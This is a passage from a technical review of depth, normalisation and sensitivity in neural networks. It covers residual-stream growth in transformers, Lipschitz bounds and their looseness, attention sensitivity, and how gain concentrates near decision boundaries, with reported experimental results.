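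BERT-Large, an older Post-Norm model, showed the reverse pattern. Its late layers were important and its early layers were dispensable. BERT differs from the other models in many ways, so Sun and colleagues also trained two models of 130 million parameters that differed only in where normalisation was placed. These models showed the same contrast, which makes the placement a likely cause. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) adds controlled comparisons between models of different depths. The layers of the deeper Pre-Norm models were less effective and more interchangeable.

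Removing late layers one at a time does not show that a model could work without all of them. Early residual networks for images also still worked when a single block was removed, because most of their short paths bypassed the removed block. A late layer may also matter for tasks that MMLU doesn't test.

The theory behind the curse is weaker than the measurements. Sun and colleagues prove that the variance of the stream grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. They derive near-identity blocks from the exponential case by assuming that the strength of the branches stays constant. But if every branch adds an output of size at most 1, a stream that starts at size 1 can't exceed size l + 1 after l blocks, even if all outputs point the same way, so its variance grows at most quadratically. Exponential growth requires later blocks to add ever larger outputs, which are then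 not negligible relative to the stream. Without exponential growth, the branches still fade, but more slowly. Their gain falls as 1/√l if the outputs are unrelated and as 1/l if they are aligned.

### The square-root fix

Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which slows the growth of the residual stream by multiplying the output of each normalisation layer by 1/√l, where l is the layer's index. The method adds no trainable weights, and it gave a lower loss than ordinary Pre-Norm in models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters.

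It is less clear that LayerNorm Scaling works by making the later layers do more. At the start of training, if the branches have a gain of one and unrelated outputs, the squared branch gain at layer 32 of an ordinary Pre-Norm network is 1/32. LayerNorm Scaling reduces the mean square of the stream from 32 to about 5, but it also reduces the mean square of the branch's input to 1/32. The squared gain is then 1/32 divided by 5, or about 1/160, so the block starts out closer to the identity than it does in the ordinary network.

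Measurements on trained models support this. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found no discernible benefit from LayerNorm Scaling on three measures of how much a model uses its depth. Interventions in later layers had smaller effects with LayerNorm Scaling than in the baseline, as if the computation had moved to earlier layers. Starting with a shallow model and adding layers during training did increase the use of depth in those experiments.

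### Growth as a code for depth

Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, dispute that the growth of the stream is a fault. They examined the learned gains of the normalisation layers in 16 language models from nine families. Before the feedforward branches, the gain vector generally grows longer from layer to layer and rotates steadily in one direction, by a total of about 143 degrees in LLaMA-2 7B. They interpret this as a learned code that gives each block its position in the network. The pattern is not clear in Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 or Gemma 7B, or in the normalisation layers before attention.

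One would also expect gains to grow with depth if later blocks had to write more strongly to affect a large residual stream, so this regular pattern in the weights doesn't establish that the network uses it as a code.

Their method, LayerRoPE, builds this pattern into the network. All layers share one vector of gains, which a few learned numbers scale and rotate according to the layer's index. The gains apply both to what each branch reads and to what it writes, whereas ordinary Pre-Norm has no gains on what branches write. In a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, the later blocks read a weaker input but wrote a much stronger output, and the write gain grew 6- to 25-fold from the first layer to the last. The stream's final variance was 4 times that of Pre-Norm and 14 times that of LayerNorm Scaling. The model still reached the Pre-Norm model's loss with 3.4 times less computation,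 by Srivastava and Kanan's estimate, which suggests that a large stream is not harmful in itself.

They also trained narrow models, 128 numbers wide, with 48 to 512 layers. The comparison includes the design from *Peri-LN* (2025), which normalises both the input and the output of each branch, and DeepNet, a form of Post-Norm that enlarges the skip and starts with smaller branch weights.

| Design | Loss as layers increase from 48 to 512 |
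|---|---|
| Post-Norm | training diverges from 192 layers |
| Peri-LN | rises beyond 96 layers |
| LayerNorm Scaling | rises beyond 96 layers |
| Pre-Norm | stops falling after 256 layers, higher at 512 |
| DeepNet | falls at every step, but stays well above LayerRoPE |
| LayerRoPE | falls almost throughout, lowest at every depth |

All the designs used the same learning rate in these results. When each design had its own best rate, Post-Norm trained at up to 256 layers, but LayerRoPE still had the lowest loss at every depth. The models were very narrow for their depth, and Srivastava and Kanan trained only one or two of each kind, so the exact turning points may not carry over to large models. At 6.7 billion parameters and 32 layers, with a learning rate not tuned for any design, the losses were 2.545 for Pre-Norm, 2.464 for LayerNorm Scaling and 2.377 for LayerRoPE.

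LayerNorm Scaling lowered the loss here too. But by the end of training, its learned gains had largely cancelled the prescribed reduction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that deep blocks need only a weaker input.

The results support adjustable strength in each layer more strongly than they support a code. In a model with 134 million parameters and the Peri-LN design, the full method lowered the loss from 3.072 to 3.025. Scaling by depth without rotation gave 3.035, and rotation without scaling gave 3.053. The disagreement with Sun and colleagues is also smaller than it looks. Every branch divides out the size of the stream before using it, so a block's effect depends on how much it adds relative to the size of the stream. A growing stream weakens later blocks only if their outputs don't grow with it.

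Post-Norm may still be viable. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) attributes its failure to gradients that vanish along the residual path, and changes that path to prevent this. The resulting models trained at more than 1,000 layers and outperformed Pre-Norm at every depth from 64 to 1,024. Everett notes that such designs lower the branch-to-skip ratio by enlarging the skip or shrinking the branch, while Pre-Norm lowers it by letting the stream grow.

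### Transformers without normalisation

Some recent transformers drop the normalisation layers and pass each number in the stream through an S-shaped curve before it enters the branch. Dynamic Tanh uses tanh(αx), with a learned α, and a variant called Derf uses the error function. Like normalisation, both keep the branch's input from growing with the stream, but they do so without computing the size of the activations.

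*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) compares gradients in normalisation-free and Pre-Norm transformers using the averaged partial Jacobian norm. This norm is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian between two layers for all n tokens of width d, divided by nd and averaged over random starting weights. It gives the mean squared gain between the two layers.

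In a simplified version of the theory, attention leaves this number unchanged, and each feedforward layer multiplies it by

1 + s q̂,

where s depends on the scale of the weights and q̂ is the mean squared slope of whatever stands in front of the branch. Let q be the mean square of the stream, which grows in proportion to depth in both designs. For a normalisation layer q̂ is 1/q, because the layer divides everything by the stream's size. An S-shaped curve acts differently. It flattens large numbers almost completely but passes on numbers near zero with undiminished slope. As the stream grows, the share of numbers near zero falls only as 1/√q, and q̂ falls at the same rate.

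The factors are therefore about 1 + c/l for Pre-Norm and 1 + c/√l for Dynamic Tanh or Derf, with a different constant c in each case. Products of the first kind grow as a power of depth, as in other normalised residual networks. Products of the second kind grow roughly as e^(2c√L), a stretched exponential, which is slower than an ordinary exponential but faster than any power. With constants chosen for illustration, the mean squared gain becomes

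| Factor at layer l | After 100 layers | After 400 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1/l | 101 | 401 |
| 1 + 1/(2√l) | 6,200 | 110 million |

The mean square of the stream grows only in proportion to depth in both rows. Relative changes therefore stay level in the upper row, but in the lower row they grow almost as much as absolute changes, until the linear approximation fails.

Alekseev tested the theory on untrained 128-block vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the predictions for the middle and deep blocks were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured values. The theory assumes that all tokens are statistically alike, which is not true of real images. The predictions were least accurate when the attention weights were large, possibly because large weights make the gradients more sensitive to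 violations of this assumption.

The starting value of α is the important number for tuning, because the constant c is proportional to it. Halving α halves the exponent, which would reduce 110 million to roughly 10,000. Training experiments on CIFAR-100 were consistent with this. Whether training succeeded depended more on depth and starting weights for Derf models than for Pre-Norm models, especially when α was large. Models with a small α tolerated a wider range of learning rates, warm-up lengths and depths. A designer who removes the normalisation layers from a deep transformer should therefore expect to retune these settings, and to start with a smaller α as the network gets deeper. The theory describes only the start of training and the experiments only its early stages, so neither predicts how sensitive a fully trained model of this kind will be.

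A small α has a drawback too. When the values in the stream are well below 1/α, the curve is nearly a straight line and does not limit the size of the branch's input. When they are far above 1/α, it flattens most of them. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) identifies this saturation as a weakness of Dynamic Tanh, whose learned scale can't adjust to each input. Its alternative bounds the input of tanh according to the data. This method saves time by not recomputing the exact variance for both branches of a block, but it brings back part of the measurement that Dynamic Tanh was meant to remove.

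## Worst-case sensitivity and why layer-by-layer bounds are loose

Unlike a gain measured at one input or averaged over random weights, the Lipschitz constant covers all inputs at once. It is the smallest number L for which

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖

holds for every pair of inputs u and v in the domain of the function f. Some functions have no such number. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so its constant is 1, but the slope of the exponential function grows without limit.

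### From the Jacobian to the worst case

To bound how much the output differs between two distant inputs, we can divide the straight line between them into many small steps. Each step changes the output by at most the step's length times the spectral norm of the local Jacobian, so the total change is at most the distance between the inputs times the largest norm along the line.

If a differentiable function has a convex domain, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, then its Lipschitz constant is the supremum of its Jacobian norms, the smallest number that none of them exceeds. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews this rule and its conditions. The rule can fail when the domain has a gap. For example, let f be −1 between −2 and −1, +1 between 1 and 2, and undefined elsewhere. Its derivative is zero wherever f is defined,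 so the rule would give a Lipschitz constant of 0. But f changes by 2 across a gap of width 2, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

Analyses of neural networks usually avoid the problem by allowing any vector as an input, so the worst case can occur at a vector that resembles no real image or text.

### Multiplying the layers' norms

When one function feeds into another, their Lipschitz constants multiply at most. ReLU and tanh have a constant of 1, so for a network with K weight matrices

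L ≤ ‖W_K‖ × … × ‖W₂‖ × ‖W₁‖,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, computed these norms for AlexNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet. Its eight weight layers had bounds between 2.75 and 11, which multiply to about 790,000, leaving out the normalisation layers.

For other activation functions, using too large a constant loosens the bound. Luo and colleagues note that earlier papers gave the logistic sigmoid a constant of 1 instead of ¼. The resulting bound is still valid, but over ten layers it is about a million times larger than it would be with ¼.

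The Lipschitz constant of a sum of two functions is at most the sum of their constants. The skip connection in a residual block has a constant of 1, so if the branch has a constant of b, the block has a constant of at most 1 + b. The bound for the whole network is the product of these factors. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* that this bound necessarily grows with depth. If b = 1 in every block, the bound for 48 blocks is 2⁴⁸, or about 3 × 10¹⁴.

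A small bound is a guarantee. Suppose a classifier chooses the class with the highest score, and the highest score exceeds the next by a margin m. An input change of length d changes the difference between two scores by at most √2 L d, so no change shorter than

m / (√2 L)

can alter the answer. A large bound guarantees almost nothing, but it doesn't prove that the network is unstable either, as Szegedy and colleagues stress.

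The bound is hard to interpret without the margin, because doubling all the scores doubles both the bound and the margin. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) tracked the product of the norms while AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10. The product kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, but the product divided by the margin fell.

### A bound of 10¹⁰⁰ for a network that does nothing

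Take two layers without activation functions:

```
A = | 10   0   |        B = | 0.1  0  |
    | 0    0.1 |            | 0    10 |
```

Suppose a matrix A stretches the first direction tenfold and shrinks the second tenfold, and a matrix B does the reverse. Their product is the identity, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1, but each matrix has a spectral norm of 10, so the layer-by-layer bound is 100. For 50 such pairs, the true constant is still 1, but the bound is 10¹⁰⁰.

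The product of the norms is a loose bound because the layers' strongest directions are misaligned. It is exact only if each layer's strongest output direction, after the activation function, matches the next layer's strongest input direction. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) calculates the resulting reduction in gain for wide layers that each have one dominant direction, chosen at random. Two random directions in a large space are almost perpendicular, but ReLU can raise their overlap to at most 1/π by switching off neurons that contribute negative terms. Each activation layer therefore lowers the achievable gain by a factor of at least π. Five weight layers have four activation layers between them, which lower it by a factor of at least about 100.

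Orthogonal matrices avoid this looseness because they stretch all directions equally. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to keep weights orthogonal. One of them, Björck's method, repeatedly replaces each singular value s with 1.5s − 0.5s³, so 0.8 becomes 0.944 and then 0.995.

Some of the activation patterns that a bound allows for can't occur. For example, if one layer has two neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the next layer subtracts the second output from the first, the result is x, with a slope of 1 everywhere. The product of the two layers' norms is 2, which would be the slope if both neurons were on together, but no input switches both on.

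Even when some input can produce the worst-case gain, that input may be far from any data. A layer normalisation with ε = 10⁻⁵ and no learned gain can enlarge a change by up to 316, but only if the activations have almost no spread. A layer-by-layer bound uses this worst case in every layer. In a Pre-Norm transformer whose attention and feedforward branches each have a constant of 1, every layer contributes a factor of 317², or about 100,000, so the bound for twelve layers is about 10⁶⁰.

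*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compared upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of trained networks with the largest ratio of output change to input change in a sample. For a version of AlexNet, the bound was 2,510 and the largest ratio was 0.0073. For GoogLeNet, a deeper image classifier, the bound was 9.67 × 10¹² and the largest ratio was 0.048. Each network's true Lipschitz constant lies between its two numbers.

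### Tighter bounds

Scaman and Virmaux proved that finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with two weight layers. The difficulty comes from finding the worst on-off pattern of the ReLUs, which can be as hard as finding the corner of a high-dimensional cube where a quadratic function is largest.

Their own method, SeqLip, solves a smaller problem at each activation layer. It splits every inner weight matrix into two halves, each with the square roots of the original singular values. For each activation layer, it then searches for the on-off pattern that gives the largest gain through the half before the layer and the half after it. The bound is the product of these gains, so it accounts for how neighbouring layers line up, but not how distant ones do. For the 50 pairs of matrices above, we calculate that SeqLip gives a bound of 10 instead of 10¹⁰⁰.

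Scaman and Virmaux tested the method on networks with 20 neurons per layer, trained to reproduce a random smooth function of two inputs. With only two inputs, they could search a fine grid for the largest gain.

| Weight layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Largest gain on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

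SeqLip removes much of the excess at ten layers, but its bound is still 144 times the largest gain found. For AlexNet, with another set of weights, it reduced the product from 36 million to 5.5 million. The 5.5 million figure is an estimate rather than a guarantee, because the layers were too large to try all patterns and the calculation used only the 200 largest singular values of each matrix.

Another approach bounds the gain only near a particular input, giving up the global guarantee. Neurons that are off throughout that neighbourhood drop out of the calculation. The small network from the beginning, with two inputs and two ReLU neurons, has a product bound of 7.32 and a true constant of 4.47. Its first neuron is always off within a distance of 0.44 of the input (1, 1), and without that neuron's weights, the norms multiply to exactly 4.47. Avant and Morgansen (2021) applied this idea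 to AlexNet and VGG-16 in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* and obtained tighter bounds than the global ones.

### Attention has no finite constant

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. For each token, attention computes a weighted average, with weights that come from the token's dot products with all the tokens. The softmax function turns these dot products into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

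The simplest case has one number per token. Let the tokens be 0, s and −s, and let the score of two tokens be their product. For the token at 0, all scores are zero, so the three weights are equal and the output is 0. Moving this token slightly to x changes the other two scores to sx and −sx. If s is large, the weights shift quickly to one side. The derivative of the output at x = 0 is

(2s² + 1)/3,

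which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. In the last case, adding 0.01 to the middle token moves its output from 0 to about 57.5. In general, the derivative grows with the variance of the tokens, and no limit on the weights can prevent this.

The constant becomes finite if a normalisation layer, for example, limits the size of the inputs, but it then depends on that limit. Kim and colleagues instead replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens, and used the same matrix for queries and keys. A distant token then gets almost no weight, even from a token at zero. The resulting bound holds for inputs of any size, but grows with the number of tokens N roughly as √N log N.

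### How sensitive the softmax is

The softmax itself is harmless: Luo and colleagues prove that its Lipschitz constant is exactly ½. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, found how its sensitivity depends on the current attention weights. If every score changes by at most a small amount δ, the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most θδ/τ, and some change of the scores reaches this limit. Here τ is the temperature, a number that divides the scores (usually 1), and

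θ = 4 × the largest value of P(1 − P),

where P is the total weight of a group of tokens and the maximum is over all possible groups. θ is 1 if some group has exactly half of the weight.

| Attention weights | θ |
|---|---|
| All on one token | 0 |
| 0.9 on one token | 0.36 |
| Equal on three tokens | 0.89 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 | 1 |
| Equal on two tokens | 1 |

When two weights are equal, raising the first score by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.01 shifts 0.005 of weight from the second to the first, a total change of 0.01. In ordinary (Euclidean) length, the change in the weights is half the change in the scores, a gain of ½, so the two results are consistent for this worst case.

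Attention can therefore become more selective without becoming less sensitive. Emadi followed three runs of a 774-million-parameter Pre-Norm model through its first 2,000 updates. The largest attention weight rose on average from 0.010 to 0.174, yet the median θ stayed at 0.995 or above in every layer measured. θ was much lower only for a minority of tokens, those with nearly all their attention on one other token. The runs covered only early training, so they don't show how common such tokens are in a fully trained model.

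For a whole attention layer with inputs of limited size, Emadi's bound has one part from changes in the values that attention averages and another from changes in the weights it gives them. The second part contains θ and grows with the square of the input size. Neither part depends on the number of tokens, because Emadi measures a change by the token it affects most. Converting the bound to one on the overall length of the change can increase it by a factor of √N. Budzinskiy and colleagues independently derived more general bounds of this kind. Emadi has withdrawn earlier claims about scaling with depth, after reviewers found an error in the derivation.

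### Training transformers under a cap

In 2025, researchers trained transformers with a Lipschitz bound that they chose in advance and enforced throughout training. They removed the normalisation layers and replaced the residual sum with a weighted average,

(1 − α) x + α F(x),

where α is one divided by the number of residual connections. If the branch F has a constant of 1, so does the average. The price is a weaker skip path, which over 24 connections retains a gain of only (23/24)²⁴, or 0.36. They also scaled attention down so that its constant is 1 for inputs of size 1.

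After every update, they limited the spectral norm of each weight matrix using one of several methods. Spectral normalisation rescales the whole matrix, which shrinks all its singular values. Spectral capping mainly reduces those that are too large. The soft version replaces each singular value s with t = s − as³, then replaces t with t + at³. With a = 0.1, this lowers a singular value of 1 to 0.973 and leaves 0.1 practically unchanged. It requires only matrix multiplications, without computing the singular values.

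The method worked best with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a fixed spectral norm. Each update can therefore raise a matrix's norm by at most a known amount, and the researchers set the strength *a* to cancel that increase.

The first comparison was between small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. A network trained with Muon and soft capping had a bound of 15.2, while one trained with the common optimiser AdamW and ordinary weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8. The two were similarly accurate on unaltered images, but the first withstood larger adversarial changes. The runs differed in both optimiser and constraint, so this pair alone can't separate the two effects. These bounds compare root-mean-square sizes. In terms of ordinary length, the bounds are about 0.87 and 435, because an image has 3,072 numbers and the output has 10.

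A small transformer with a bound below 2 predicted the next character of Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. Its loss of 1.29 was lower than the 1.47 of a public baseline, though the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. With 145 million parameters on web text, the trade-off between a low bound and accuracy was much worse.

| Limit on each weight norm | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
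|---|---|---|---|
| 1, normalisation | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8, hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16, normalisation | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| Unmodified baseline | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model that matched the baseline also needed four times as much text. The modified design diverged without any limit on the weights, so limiting their norms stabilized training even where the resulting bound was useless as a guarantee about the output.

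With a limit of 16 each, the two matrices of a feedforward branch allow a gain of 256, which averaging with the skip connection reduces to (23 + 256)/24, or about 12. Twenty-four such factors would give about 10²⁶, far less than the bound of 10²⁶⁴. Attention accounts for most of the rest, because its bound grows with the square of the activations' size, and the guaranteed limit on that size also grows from branch to branch. The overall bound therefore allows for enormous activations, although none above 160 appeared in a batch of 393,000 tokens.

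The researchers note that the small activations suggest the bound is extremely loose, but activations of modest size can still have steep derivatives. The actual sensitivity of these models could be anywhere below the bound, and finding it at real inputs would require computing their Jacobians there.

The bound of 10 is a limited guarantee because it covers only small changes to the vectors that represent the tokens. These vectors have a size of at most 1, so replacing one token with another can change the input by up to 2. The bound then allows the output scores to change by up to 20, which is enough to alter most predictions.

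The low accuracy at this bound doesn't show that a good language model must be steep, because training kept the calculated bound low, which excludes many functions whose true constant is just as small. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* proves that one class of transformers, Lipschitz by construction, can approximate any function within a Lipschitz-constrained space. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Researchers have scaled image classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to between one and two billion parameters, using orthogonal matrices and a variant of the absolute value as the activation function. The layer-by-layer bound is fairly tight for such networks because almost every layer has a gain near one in all directions.

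## Local amplification near decision boundaries

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where its answer switches from one class to another. To give different answers to two similar inputs, a network has to change its output over the short distance between them. By the same bound that gives the Lipschitz constant, the gain on the line joining two inputs u and v must satisfy

largest gain on the line ≥ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖.

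Suppose a network should return 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and two inputs of different classes lie 0.1 apart. If the network returns the correct value for both, its gain must reach at least 20 somewhere between them. The gain can be zero between two inputs of the same class.

The gain must vary between inputs if the output has limits, as a probability does, although the inequality alone doesn't prove this. If a smooth network with one output had the same positive gain g at every input, we could keep moving in the direction in which the output rises fastest. The output would rise by g per unit of distance and eventually pass any limit.

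The scores that a classifier converts into probabilities have no such limits. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) prove in *Pay attention to your loss* that practically any boundary between two classes is the zero line of some function whose gain is one almost everywhere. An example is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, which gives inputs close to the boundary scores close to zero. Whether a trained classifier must amplify more near its boundary therefore depends on which output we look at and on the training objective.

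### An exponent for each input

The finite-time Lyapunov exponent of a network with L layers at an input x is

λ(x) = (1/L) ln s₁(x),

where s₁(x) is the spectral norm of the input-output Jacobian at x. The ordinary Lyapunov exponent describes the limit of infinite depth, while this one varies from input to input. A spectral norm of 20 gives an exponent of 0.37 in an 8-layer network and 0.19 in a 16-layer one, so comparisons between depths are easier with Lλ, the logarithm of the norm itself.

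In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (2023), Storm, Linander and colleagues mapped these exponents in fully connected tanh networks, using the Jacobian from the input to the last hidden layer. Their toy problem had 40,000 points in a plane, with a circular boundary between two classes whose target outputs were 1 and −1. In narrow, deep networks, the largest exponents formed a ridge along the circle, and in the deepest of these networks, the direction of greatest gain was perpendicular to the circle.

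On the ridge, Lλ levelled off once the networks were deep enough, at a higher value when the data points were denser. The separation inequality explains both. The output has to change by about one across the typical gap between neighbouring points on opposite sides of the boundary, and denser points leave smaller gaps, so the output must change more steeply. Training thus kept the largest gain from compounding with depth, although the second singular value still shrank exponentially.

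Storm and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons on MNIST, reaching an accuracy of 98.88%. Exponents were small or negative in the middle of each digit's cluster and larger around its edges. Test images with larger exponents had higher error rates and higher predictive uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the averaged predictions of ten separately trained networks. Along a path that gradually altered a 9 until the network classified it as a 4, the exponent rose towards the boundary and fell again beyond it. This evidence for ridges in the 784-dimensional input space is indirect, because it relies on correlations and one path rather than measured distances to the boundary.

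### Why the ridges fade in wide networks

The ridges in the toy problem gradually disappeared as the networks became wider. A wide network can separate the classes without them, because its random hidden layers spread the inputs over so many dimensions that training the output weights is enough. Storm and colleagues confirmed this by training only the output weights of networks with two random hidden layers. The error fell as width increased, though full training still gave a lower error.

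Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, calculated how an infinitely wide random layer stretches its inputs. The magnification depends only on the length of the input vector, so it can't follow a decision boundary. Training barely changes the hidden layers in this infinite-width limit. In networks whose hidden layers did learn, including residual networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found greater magnification near boundaries. They measured how much the network enlarges a small volume of inputs, a quantity that depends on all the Jacobian's singular values, not only the largest.

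The size of the starting weights, as well as the width, affects how much hidden layers learn. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, compared networks 100 neurons wide that started with small or large weights. With small starting weights, the hidden layers came to ignore irrelevant inputs, while with large ones they stayed close to their random starting state. Only the networks with small starting weights gave correct answers in a region left out of training.

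### When the gain peaks at the boundary

In *Dynamics to decision*, Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) worked out when a ridge of high gain must coincide with the decision boundary. Their main results assume that the classes are equally common and that each class's inputs are normally distributed with the same variance σ² in every direction. They also assume that the network can represent the best possible classifier and that training finds it, as if the data were unlimited.

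With two classes, the boundary is the flat surface halfway between the class means. Let r be the distance from it, and let α be the distance between the means divided by σ². The correct probability of one class is then the logistic sigmoid of αr, so the gain is

α p (1 − p),

where p is that probability. The gain peaks at the boundary, where p is one half, and the most amplified direction is perpendicular to the boundary at every input. The same holds locally for curved boundaries if the probability depends on distance in the same way.

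The result for the scores depends on the loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For α = 2, the formulas give these gains:

| Output | Loss | At the boundary | At distance 1 | At distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | cross-entropy | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.035 |
| Score | squared error, targets 1 and −1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.071 |
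| Score | cross-entropy | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three rows have the same boundary, but the last has no ridge because the optimal score under cross-entropy is a straight-line function of the input. The ridge appears only when the network converts this score into a probability. Storm and colleagues' toy networks used squared error with targets of 1 and −1, for which the theory predicts a ridge in the output.

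With three or more classes whose means are all equally far apart, the direction of greatest gain in the probabilities is still perpendicular to the boundary between two classes. However, the gain can be lower at the boundary than on either side of it. For three classes, let a be the probability of each of the two tied classes. The gain peaks at the boundary if a is above about 0.379, but rises on both sides if a is below that, which happens near the point where all three classes meet. At that point, the gain is proportional to 1/3, but where one class has a probability of 1/2 and the others have 1/4 each, it is proportional to 0.375. The gain rises because stepping from the boundary into one class's region brings that class closer to an even balance against the other two combined.

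Panahi and colleagues tested these results on networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of four neurons. In the two-class network, the peak gain was 0.507, compared with a predicted 0.5. The three-class network had a valley at a = 0.35 and a peak at a = 0.40, as predicted. These tests confirm the formulas under conditions close to those the formulas assume, but don't show how well the formulas describe large classifiers of real images.

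A hidden layer may have no ridge at the decision boundary even when the output has one. In one counterexample, the hidden layer computes tanh(x₁) and tanh(2(x₁ − 1)), and the output uses only the first. The hidden layer's gain is 1.01 at the boundary, x₁ = 0, and 2.04 at x₁ = 1, where almost all of it comes from the neuron that the output ignores. A hidden layer must have a ridge at the boundary if the part of its gain that affects the output falls off fast enough on both sides and the part that doesn't is small enough.

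### Training against the ridges, and towards them

Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, studied ridges in neural differential equations. These are residual networks in the limit of infinitely many blocks that each make an infinitesimal change, so the state x follows

dx/dt = f(x, t)

from time 0 to time T, where f has trained weights. The exponent is the logarithm of the spectral norm divided by T instead of by the number of layers. They used T = 10, which they computed in 100 steps, and 4,000 points forming two interlocking crescents.

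One network was trained with the same f throughout, and another switched between five simpler functions. In both, a ridge of large exponents followed the decision boundary only roughly, because the exponents leave out the final linear layer. The early motion straightened the curved boundary between the crescents, and the later motion mainly moved the classes apart.

Kuehn and Wöhrer tried to weaken the ridge by adding a penalty to the loss for exponents above 0.05. Penalising the whole time interval lowered the exponents almost everywhere in the network with a constant f, but the final layer compensated with a higher gain, and the predictions hardly changed. Penalising only the first 2 of the 10 time units removed the middle part of the ridge and widened the band of inputs with a predicted probability close to one half, while the network still separated the classes. The penalty requires differentiating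 a derivative, and the computation this takes grows with the square of the time covered, so penalising the shorter interval takes about 1/25 as much computation.

They describe the result as improved robustness to adversarial examples but report no accuracy under attack. A wider band of low confidence can make an attack easier to notice, since a slightly altered input is less likely to get a confident wrong answer. Widening the band doesn't by itself move the boundary away from the data, so a change as small as before may still alter the answer.

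Panahi and colleagues trained networks in nearly the opposite way. They used penalties that concentrate the hidden layers' gain at the decision boundary and suppress it elsewhere, and another that discourages changes to the original scores. On the same kind of crescent-shaped data, 0.12% of test points had a higher hidden gain than the nearest boundary point, compared with 19.2% after further ordinary training. Accuracy was practically the same.

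They too report better robustness, because the median estimated distance to the boundary rose from 0.95 to 2.18. The estimate divides the score by the local gain, which is accurate only if the gain is constant between the input and the boundary. If the score is tanh(r), where r is the true distance to the boundary, an input at r = 2 gets an estimate of 13.6. Concentrating the gain at the boundary therefore raises the estimate even if the boundary does not move.

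### Needed and excess gain

If classes overlap, the correct probabilities change at a definite rate near the boundary, which is α/4 in the two-class case above. A classifier with a gain above this rate is overconfident there, and one with a gain below it is underconfident. Brandon and colleagues found that adding noise to the inputs during training lowered the gain near the boundary, and the outputs closely matched the correct probabilities they had calculated for that amount of noise.

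If the classes don't overlap, there is no such standard, because a network that classifies every training input correctly can always lower its cross-entropy by scaling up its scores. Rescaling all the scores changes the gain without changing any decision or, as Béthune and colleagues point out, the network's robustness to attacks, so the size of the gain isn't evidence of a fault. A better test compares the boundary's distance from the data with the largest distance it could have.

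Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between classes in four image collections. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images, the distance between images of different classes was at least three times the size of a typical adversarial change. They also proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier whose scores have a gain of at most 1/r can classify every input correctly, even after any change smaller than r. This classifier scores each class by the input's distance to it, divided by r, and picks the class with the lowest score.

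In CIFAR-10, every test image was at least 0.220 from any training image of another class, so a boundary halfway between them would leave at least 0.11 on each side. Yet changes of at most 0.031 reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 93.8% to zero. If the correct class leads by a margin m, a change of at most 0.031 must remove that lead, which requires a gain of at least m/0.031 in the difference between two scores. With a boundary 0.11 away, a gain of m/0.11 could have been enough. The network's gain near its test images is therefore at least 3.5 times what the separation of the classes requires, whatever the scale of the scores.

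Other training methods reduced the excess. Adversarial training uses altered images as training examples, and TRADES penalises changes in the output near each image. The last column gives the largest ratio of output change to pixel change found near each test image, averaged over the images.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Local gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 |
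| Penalty on the input gradient | 80.7% | 21.3% | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES, strongest penalty | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13 |

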